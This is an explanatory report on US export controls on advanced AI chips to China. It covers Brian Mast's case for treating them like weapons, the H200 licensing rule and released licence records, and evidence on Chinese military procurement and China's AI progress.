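# Brian Mast on Advanced AI Chips as Strategic Assets in US–China Competition

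## How does the United States control AI chip sales to China, and what part does Brian Mast play?

Brian Mast, a Republican from Florida, has chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives since January 2025. The committee handles the laws that control exports of sensitive technology. As chairman, Mast has argued that the most advanced AI chips are strategic assets, closer to weapons than to ordinary electronics, and that Congress should be able to stop their sale to China. President Donald Trump, the leader of Mast's party, has been more permissive. Since December 2025, his administration has allowed Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of these chips, to sell some of their powerful models to Chinese companies under conditions.

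### What the chips do and who decides on a sale

An advanced AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run large AI models in data centres. Training means making a model by passing huge amounts of data through it, and inference means running the finished model to answer users. Both require an enormous number of parallel calculations, as Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, so developers want as many chips as they can get. They call the total processing power available to them "compute". The same chip can serve an online shop or a military laboratory, so US law treats it as a dual-use good, one with both civilian and military uses.

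A company that wants to ship such a chip to China must apply for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department. The application lists the chip, its technical specifications and the buyer. BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse it. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gives them this power.

The outcome of an application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has already set for that class of goods and destination. Under a "presumption of denial," the default is refusal, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case review," the agencies weigh each sale on its facts. BIS can move a chip from one policy to the other without asking for public comment, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

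Congress wrote ECRA and can amend it, but it can block a particular chip sale only by passing a new law. By contrast, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive branch to notify Congress before approving a major arms sale, and both houses can then vote to disapprove it.

Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees licensing policy for both munitions and dual-use equipment and technology, according to the committee's *Jurisdiction* page. He was already acting as chairman on 8 January 2025, when the committee announced its subcommittee leaders (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025). In July 2025 the committee approved six bills to loosen controls on arms exports, one of them on a party-line vote of 27 to 23 (Shetty, 2025). Members have been less divided on dual-use goods. In April 2026 they backed two amendments to ECRA by 44 votes to none (U.S. House of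 Representatives, 2026). One would speed up decisions on the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign firms that face special licence requirements, and the committee worked from a text that Mast had supplied.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 approval

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022, under President Joe Biden. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, which performed just under the limits.

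On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration closed that gap. Officials told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send the H20 to China because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the company's filing with the US securities regulator (Nvidia, 2025). Five days later they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department put AMD's comparable MI308 under the same restriction, Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In practice, the licence requirement worked as a ban. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to make a further $2.5 billion in H20 sales.

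The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration let H20 sales resume, but Chinese officials told the country's companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely that the officials wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for something better.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell its equivalent, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling American chips to Chinese developers preserves US revenue and some leverage, while withholding them would send the business to Huawei and other Chinese makers and strengthen them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau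 statement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Mast did not criticize this decision at first. When Fox News asked him that December to describe the White House's reasoning, he answered, "Dominate." He said Kessler had briefed him privately and that there was "a very specific strategy being executed" to widen the American lead in chips, software and cloud services. He also worried about red tape. Allies constantly complained to him about waiting years for weapons they had paid for, and he did not want a system so "encumbered" by concern over one adversary that American industry could not compete. But he asked Kessler to brief more members of Congress, since colleagues "naturally have questions".

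Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that on 19 December, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a review of AI chip sales to adversaries modelled on its review of arms sales. This was a quick change of position for Mast, who had just warned against encumbered sales. The two positions are partly compatible, because the arms-sale delays he complained of affect allies, while the bill targets adversaries. But his remark to Fox News was about the drawbacks of building controls around "one adversary", and his bill adds a control of that kind.

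### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the December announcement into regulation on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance multiplies the operations a chip can carry out each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so that chips using different number formats can be compared. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits and remain barred.

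To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a good deal:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and no factory capacity that would have served them will go to China's order.
- The chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, and no such user will get remote access to them.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of the intended cloud users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
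- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sampling if it likes, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

For each chip model, the total processing power exported to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to American customers. The American total runs from the product's launch to the date of the application, so past US sales count towards what China may buy. Khawam estimated the resulting allowance at nearly 900,000 chips with the H200's processing power.

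Trump imposed the 25% charge through a proclamation on 14 January, separate from the BIS rule, as a tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced*. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because the licensing rule routes them through American customs first. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory tests have to take place there too. Critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal.

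Most of the conditions depend on promises from exporters and their Chinese customers. BIS committed to checking the certifications "routinely", using whatever methods it considers appropriate. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that it could, because buyers can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that no policy can allow these sales while being enforceable and protecting national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms to Congress in February, saying they were strict and that Nvidia "must live with" them.

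### The licence records of November 2026

For ten months outsiders could only guess how BIS was applying the rule, because the government normally keeps licence applications confidential. ECRA allows an exception when secrecy would be against the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to use that exception, and Mast published the records. The committee's statement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

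Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3,444,160 H200 and MI325X chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 licence applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, figures that Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also gives. Suppliers had applied to sell 948,950 chips to Alibaba and its affiliates, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*.

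So BIS approved about a quarter of the chips companies requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, took this as a sign that the agency was not approving everything "willy nilly". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, saw "little scrutiny". The approval rate alone is weak evidence for Rasgon's reading, because the approved total is very close to the roughly 900,000 chips that Khawam had estimated as the most the 50% cap would allow. The comparison is rough because each model has its own cap, but BIS may have refused or held back the other 2.6 million chips largely because approving them would have exceeded the caps, whatever it thought of the buyers.

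It is unclear how many chips reached China. BIS compiled its summary on 11 May 2026 and marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Nvidia now says it made limited, lawful shipments and has "since stopped shipping H200s to China". It still reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, attributed the low sales to Beijing, which had not authorised the imports. The figure of 879,868 counts chips the US government approved for export, and the records do not show that China received that many.

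Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, which names firms it believes work with or for China's armed forces. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. McGuire called a share of that size "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out any serious security review. But some of the approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law. That defence is weakest for Tencent, which Khawam was already describing as a listed company in early March. The January rule bars sales to a "military end user", but the export regulations have their own definition of that term, and being on the Pentagon's list is not one of its tests. BIS could therefore approve a sale to a listed company without breaking its own rule. Mast, who is also investigating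 how Nvidia and BIS handled the applications, plainly thinks it should not have done so.

### What has changed since January

BIS has tightened the controls twice in 2026, both times to deal with Chinese companies that obtain American chips outside China. On 31 May it stated that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips, including Blackwell, to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. An enforcement gap of about 18 months may have let Chinese firms buy such chips abroad without a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump officials disputed that the gap had ever existed.

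The larger change concerns chip rental and took effect on 19 November, the day Mast released the licence records. A Chinese company that cannot import a Blackwell chip could still pay to use one in a data centre in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling, a small installation by industry standards. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an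 exception for American-owned buyers, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will be diverted.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security included the unusual detail that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed its release. The January policy still covers direct H200 sales to buyers in China. The Commerce Department cited that policy as the basis for its licensing decisions when it responded to Mast's disclosure.

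## Why does Mast treat AI chips like weapons, and how far does the comparison hold?

Mast made his fullest case for treating AI chips like weapons at a committee hearing on 14 January 2026, the day before the H200 rule appeared, and repeated it in a February speech to the Ripon Society, a Republican-leaning policy group. He argues that armed forces use AI for command, intelligence, targeting, cyber operations and nuclear planning, and that advanced chips power that AI. He says the Chinese companies that want the chips, including Alibaba and Tencent, work for China's military. A chip sale can therefore shift military advantage, he concludes, and Congress should oversee it as it oversees missile sales.

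Mast said at the hearing that AI can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). He said he already reviews sales of fighter jets, jet engines, avionics and missiles, and asked for the same oversight of any "military enabling chip". In February he said he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank, and that Americans should think "very seriously" before selling China their most advanced chips, according to The Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort*. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who testified in January, went further, comparing the H200 decision to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet, MeriTalk reported.

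Mast also limits the argument. He told the Ripon Society that Congress had no "business telling our chip companies where to sell their products", except that these products bear on real warfare. At the hearing he conceded, "Not every chip sale is a military sale," but added that many are. His example of a harmless product is an Xbox. Gaming and military hardware are harder to separate than that example suggests, because GPUs began as gaming parts and the most powerful gaming cards now fall under export controls. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a Shanghai Maritime University tender for ten Nvidia gaming cards alongside two data-centre chips.

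A bigger difficulty is that Mast's reasons are not all military. He told the hearing that China buys a chip to take it from an American company, to put a Chinese company ahead of an American one, or to strengthen its armed forces. In May he said the United States withholds F-35s because it does not want its rivals to be its equals "militarily, or any other way", according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China*. Wanting American companies to stay ahead may be a good reason to restrict chips, but the comparison with jets can support only the military reason.

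### Which military uses need data-centre chips?

The chips in dispute are large and use a lot of power. An H200 can draw about 700 watts and usually sits in a server with seven others. Much of what Mast describes runs on servers like this. He told the Ripon Society that analysts use AI to identify targets, translate audio and text, and combine several sources of intelligence at once.

China's military wants the same things. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick (April 2026), gives more recent examples. In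 March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, and an August 2025 request was for a system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. These documents are good evidence of what Chinese units want but weaker evidence of what they have in service, and McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot make comprehensive claims about adoption.

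Drone swarms are Mast's most vivid example, but they fit the argument less well. He compared the drones over Ukraine to "a swarm of killer bees" and said chips make their coordination possible. But a small attack drone cannot carry a 700-watt processor, and jamming can cut its link to a distant server. It has to steer and recognise objects largely with a small, low-power onboard processor, which is a different product from an H200. Data-centre chips matter earlier, when engineers train the drone's software and test it in simulation. They may also matter for the system that directs the swarm. McFaul and Bresnick found a Chinese request for software to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Blocking H200 sales could slow that work, but it would not cut off the supply of onboard processors.

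The nuclear example has the least public evidence. Mast said an enemy could use AI to calculate where American missile defences have gaps, and a data centre could plausibly do this. The closest evidence McFaul and Bresnick report is of experiments using AI to track activity at sea and improve space capabilities, which they think could erode American advantages in both areas.

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, but one laboratory can run a finished model on very few. In May 2025 a Chinese military research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, the H200's predecessor, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of two Chinese language models. BIS has approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba alone. If the military's own needs are often as small as that laboratory's, large commercial sales probably help the military mainly through the models that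 civilian companies train.

### Does China's military use American chips?

China's military has tried to buy AI chips. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Military buyers also want the weaker chips that Washington has at times considered safe enough to sell to China. One request, from July 2025, was for a server with H20s.

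In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a study for the data firm WireScreen, Costello (2026) used more than 3,800 military and government records to trace the Chinese military's purchasing through 374 companies and institutions. Costello describes military buyers using intermediaries and shell companies, and American chips hidden inside servers labeled "domestic". The study concludes that export controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access.

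The same research found 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China. Some of these requests may not have led to deliveries, and some of the purchases may have been legal because the count starts three years before the 2022 controls.

The documented amounts are small. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The true total is probably higher, because buyers often hide the chips in large orders for other equipment. Some of these institutions have defence ties, but the stated purposes in C4ADS's examples include medical AI and a communications platform. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that restricted chips reach China than that its military uses them. McFaul and Bresnick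 say they cannot assess the scale of military use from their own documents.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China's military is unlikely to use American AI chips. "We don't have to worry about it," he told CNN in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips*). He reasoned that the military "simply can't rely" on American technology because Washington could limit the supply at any time. In the same interview, he said China already had plenty of computing power (Desmarais, 2025, *China doesn’t need NVIDIA chips for military power, CEO says*). That October, Nvidia responded to Reuters' findings about Chinese military purchasing by calling military use of restricted products a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance (Taipei Times, 2025).

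Some evidence supports Huang. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that the military increasingly uses contractors that claim to run only on Chinese hardware such as Huawei's, although Reuters could not confirm this. Huang is probably right that a cautious military would avoid building a weapon it must maintain for decades around a chip whose supply Washington can cut off. But a research laboratory risks much less by relying on such chips, because it can use the ones it has until they fail. The requests also continued after the controls began.

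Huang's point about existing computing power is harder to dismiss. If a military laboratory needs sixteen chips, China can find them whatever Washington does about the next 75,000. McFaul and Bresnick's best answer is that Chinese companies train models on American chips and the military then adopts those models. Huang's claim that soldiers would avoid American hardware does not address that.

Huang was much less certain in sworn testimony to two House committees on 1 December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said he was not aware that China's military used Nvidia chips, was unfamiliar with the military uses of his technology, and would defer to the government on them. This summary comes from the Republican majority, and the committee's chairman is one of Huang's main critics. But CBS News' *Huang's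 testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* noted a similar contrast with his earlier assurances.

Huang testified that he was unaware of military use but did not deny it, so his testimony is little evidence of what China's military does. It does weaken his 2025 assurance that the public need not worry, because someone who does not know how militaries use the chips is poorly placed to give one. Costello's findings had been public for six months when Huang testified.

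### Do Alibaba and Tencent work for the military?

At the January hearing, Mast called DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent "direct contractors" of the Chinese Communist Party who were working to strengthen China's military. Tencent has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since 2025 and has sought removal, but the Pentagon did not add Alibaba until June 2026, five months after the hearing, according to Fortune (2026). An updated list naming Alibaba appeared in February, but the Pentagon withdrew it within minutes without explanation.

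The Pentagon's listing of a firm as a "Chinese military company" is a serious official judgement that the firm has some link to China's military or its industrial base, but it does not show that the firm would use a particular shipment of chips for military work. Under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, a company qualifies if the military owns or controls it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor", a category that includes firms with research ties to China's industry ministry. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian industry for defence. The Pentagon does not have to publish its evidence, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, and Tencent called its own inclusion "a mistake". The Pentagon also changes its mind about companies, and in June it removed ten while adding 65, according to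 WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

Contract data give Mast's broader claim some support. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of military AI contracts, CSET found that eleven of the fifteen leading winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. But newer private suppliers, most of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of CSET's other categories. This shows that China's military buys AI from commercial companies, but not that Alibaba or Tencent are direct military contractors.

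Mast may not need to show it. One of the two models the military laboratory wanted to run on its sixteen H100s was Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models for anyone to download, so a laboratory can use one without signing a contract or telling the company. If Alibaba trains a better Qwen on American chips and releases it, China's military can benefit without ever dealing with Alibaba. This supports Mast's conclusion better than his claim about contractors does. It is also a gap in the January rule, which keeps the chips from military users but does not stop those users from using a model that a civilian company trained on the chips.

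But this version of the argument is less like the case for restricting arms sales. It would apply to any Chinese company that trains a strong model, even if the company's intentions are peaceful, and a foreign military can also download an openly released American model. The concern becomes China's progress in AI as a whole, which benefits its military along with many others.

### Where a chip differs from a fighter jet

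A fighter jet has one main purpose, and a government that buys one plainly intends to arm itself. But a company can use the same H200 to recommend videos and to simulate a missile. This weakens the analogy, because refusing to sell the chip also blocks a great deal of ordinary business, which refusing to sell an F-35 does not. The chip's flexibility is also a reason for caution, because even an honest buyer's plans are a poor guide to how someone will use it two years later.

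Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the January hearing that Chinese companies try to buy chips by the million because total scale matters as well as the power of each chip, according to Medill on the Hill. A few dozen advanced jets can change a regional balance, while a few dozen H200s are a modest research cluster. So it makes little sense to treat each chip as a weapon, but more sense to worry about hundreds of thousands of them. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that American companies should be allowed to sell older generations abroad if the government permits it. Scale complicates that view because, although a chip is outdated within a few years, enough older chips can still add up to a lot of compute.

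Chips also need far less support from their maker after delivery than fighter jets do. A foreign air force that flies American jets needs American spare parts and technical help for decades, and Washington can withhold them if relations sour. Huang's argument that a foreign military cannot rely on American technology therefore fits jets better than it fits the chips he sells.

The seller also quickly loses track of chips. Nvidia sells to computer manufacturers, which build the chips into systems for data centres and cloud companies, and those companies may then rent them out. Huang called this supply chain "very complicated" at the Senate hearing, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), and acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. When a senator asked about firms that rent out compute, Huang replied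 that their users are "not my customers", Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Renting has no real equivalent for fighter jets. McFaul and Bresnick found that in July 2024 a Chinese military unit asked for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The unit could therefore have used American hardware without owning it.

On 4 December Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned that Nvidia's chips could be dangerous "in the wrong hands", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia struggles to find out who ends up with its chips. It has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence that helps verify where they are, but Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept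 it. Without reliable tracking, the United States has the most control over a chip before it ships.

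## What does Mast say about China's progress in AI, and does the evidence agree?

Blocking chip exports matters only if China cannot easily replace the chips, and Mast told the January 2026 hearing that it cannot. In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said America leads in AI and that its lead grew after Trump blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking tools to China in 2019. He said China cannot make cutting-edge AI chips at scale and is "lucky" to get 30 working chips out of every 100 it tries to make. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, he said, China would "likely overtake us". He also thinks a lead in AI compounds, because AI helps to improve other AI.

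The evidence from 2026 supports him well on manufacturing and poorly on the idea that the American lead keeps growing.

### Can China make enough chips?

Mast's figure of 30 in 100, for which he gave no source, is a claim about yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that are usable. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. Neither company publishes its yields, so only outside estimates are public. The figure also matters less than it seems to, because a factory with a poor yield can still make many chips if it processes enough wafers, though each chip costs more.

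Total output is the better test, and it supports Mast. The January rule's allowance was nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, a unit that converts weaker chips into the H200's processing power. Khawam estimated that this was roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, which implies Chinese output of about 450,000. Suppliers applied to sell China 3.4 million American chips in the six months to May. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but even half that number would be several times what China can make.

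At its annual conference in September, Huawei admitted that its chip supply cannot keep up with demand, but brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The 960 goes on sale in 2027. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and the company is trying to make up the difference partly by linking many of them into large clusters, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

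Mast says the US lead in chips grew after 2019, and one rough comparison suggests that it has grown recently. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, but has only about a seventh of the throughput of the newer Blackwell B300 in a low-precision number format. Hart writes for a small trade site, and the second figure exaggerates the difference because Nvidia built Blackwell for that format. Any growth in the lead is also hard to attribute to the 2019 tool restrictions in particular, because Washington added much broader controls in 2022 and Nvidia was improving quickly anyway.

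Huawei's sales make China's progress look stronger. Its chairman Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company admits that reliable market figures are hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart adds that revenue at Biren, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. But the US and Chinese governments have kept most of Nvidia's data-centre chips out of China, so Huawei can lead that market while its customers are still short of compute.

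### How far behind are China's models?

Mast is right that America leads in models as well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

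Other measures make the race look much closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The article also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

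These findings are compatible, because a score gap of 3% can correspond to seven months of work if the leading models all score close together. Months are the more useful unit for Mast's argument, since he cares about how long America would have a capability before China did.

None of this fits the claim that the lead keeps growing. DW says China has gone from up to five years behind to just a few months. CAISI's figure of eight months is close to Epoch's long-run average of seven, but a compounding lead should have grown by now. Followers can counter compounding by reading published research, hiring people who have seen a method work, and studying the leader's products.

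Mast could still turn out to be right. A lab with better models can use them to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and this effect should strengthen as the models improve. If progress speeds up, a steady seven-month gap also becomes a larger difference in capability. Ahmed (2026) offers some recent support for a widening gap, reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold. But nine months is well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023.

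### What did DeepSeek show?

The Chinese company DeepSeek became the main test case for export controls in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and coding, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It said V3's full training took only 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, a weakened chip, to comply with the 2022 controls, and the US government barred its export to China in 2023.

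Many people concluded that the controls had failed. They reasoned that if a Chinese company could nearly match American developers with fewer and weaker chips, withholding the best chips had achieved little and might even have led Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

Supporters of controls drew the opposite lesson at a House Science Committee hearing that year, which CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* covered. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked where China's industry might be if US policy had been different. He pointed out that DeepSeek had grown out of a high-frequency trading firm and inherited the firm's computing infrastructure and talent. Allen expected DeepSeek to need better chips for its next major advance. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had similarly said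 in 2024 that even the best Chinese developers needed about twice the computing power of their Western counterparts to get the same performance. Liang had an interest in attracting more support for Chinese chips, but he said this before R1 made the controls publicly controversial.

The 2.788 million hours are also a poor measure of how much compute DeepSeek had. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the House select committee on China cited an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek owned at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. If all of them had been H800s working at full efficiency, they could have done V3's reported training in about two days. DeepSeek could have used them the rest of the time for failed experiments, other models and serving users, which the 2.788 million hours don't include.

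Later events favour the view that chips remained a bottleneck. Fifteen months after R1, DeepSeek's new flagship was still about eight months behind. According to Khawam, Alibaba's top AI scientist said in January 2026 that the chance of the world's leading AI company being Chinese within five years was 20% at most, and named the shortage of compute as the main reason. But R1 also shows the limits of controls, which did not keep a well-equipped Chinese company from getting close to the frontier. A delay of several months may be most of what they can achieve.

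American engineers also contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency. On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. The letter reports that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek make training much more efficient by designing its algorithms, software and hardware use together (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-use product for its business customers.

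Moolenaar then cites Jamestown Foundation research on military use of the models. Chinese military hospitals and defence mobilisation offices have reportedly deployed them, and military units are testing DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work. He concludes that the H200 rule's ban on military users needs rigorous enforcement, even if that stops H200 exports to China altogether.

The letter is good evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek substantially, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek could not have managed without that help. Moolenaar acknowledges that DeepSeek looked like an ordinary civilian lab at the time and was not on any US blacklist. This is a bigger problem for the January rule than for Nvidia. The rule asks exporters to certify that their customers have no military role, and Nvidia could have certified this about DeepSeek in good faith.

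These are Moolenaar's findings, and Mast has said much less about DeepSeek. No public reaction by Mast to R1 from 2025 has been found. The early response in Congress came from Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat. On 30 January 2025, they urged the White House to consider controls on the chips DeepSeek used, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

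A year later Mast described DeepSeek as one of the Chinese Communist Party's "direct contractors". Moolenaar's letter does not establish that the company is a contractor, because the military can use DeepSeek's free models, like Alibaba's, without a contract.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang and David Sacks accept that China wants American chips, but they favor selling them to keep China dependent on US technology. According to Khawam, Sacks thinks strict controls have already backfired by shifting market share to the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

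The argument also depends on software. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's tools, and moving to Huawei's means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. As long as they can buy Nvidia chips, few will switch, and Huawei will lack the customers whose complaints and improvements would make its tools better. Liang complained about this problem in 2024, saying that many Chinese chip projects could not develop because they had no technical community behind them.

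Mast answered Huang in an interview published on 3 December in *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). He called the idea that sales would stop China from developing its own chips "totally false" and "dangerous". He also dismissed Huang's assurance, in testimony two days earlier, that he does not want to sell China America's most advanced chips. Mast believes Huang would sell Blackwells tomorrow if he could. He also argued that the military risk makes the commercial argument moot.

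Beijing's behaviour is the best available test of whether chip sales can make China dependent, and so far it has resisted dependence. After telling companies to avoid the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials called emergency meetings about the H200 and told the big technology firms to pause their orders. In July 2026 they reportedly offered to allow limited purchases, probably fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Companies were to use the H200s for training and give priority to Chinese processors for inference.

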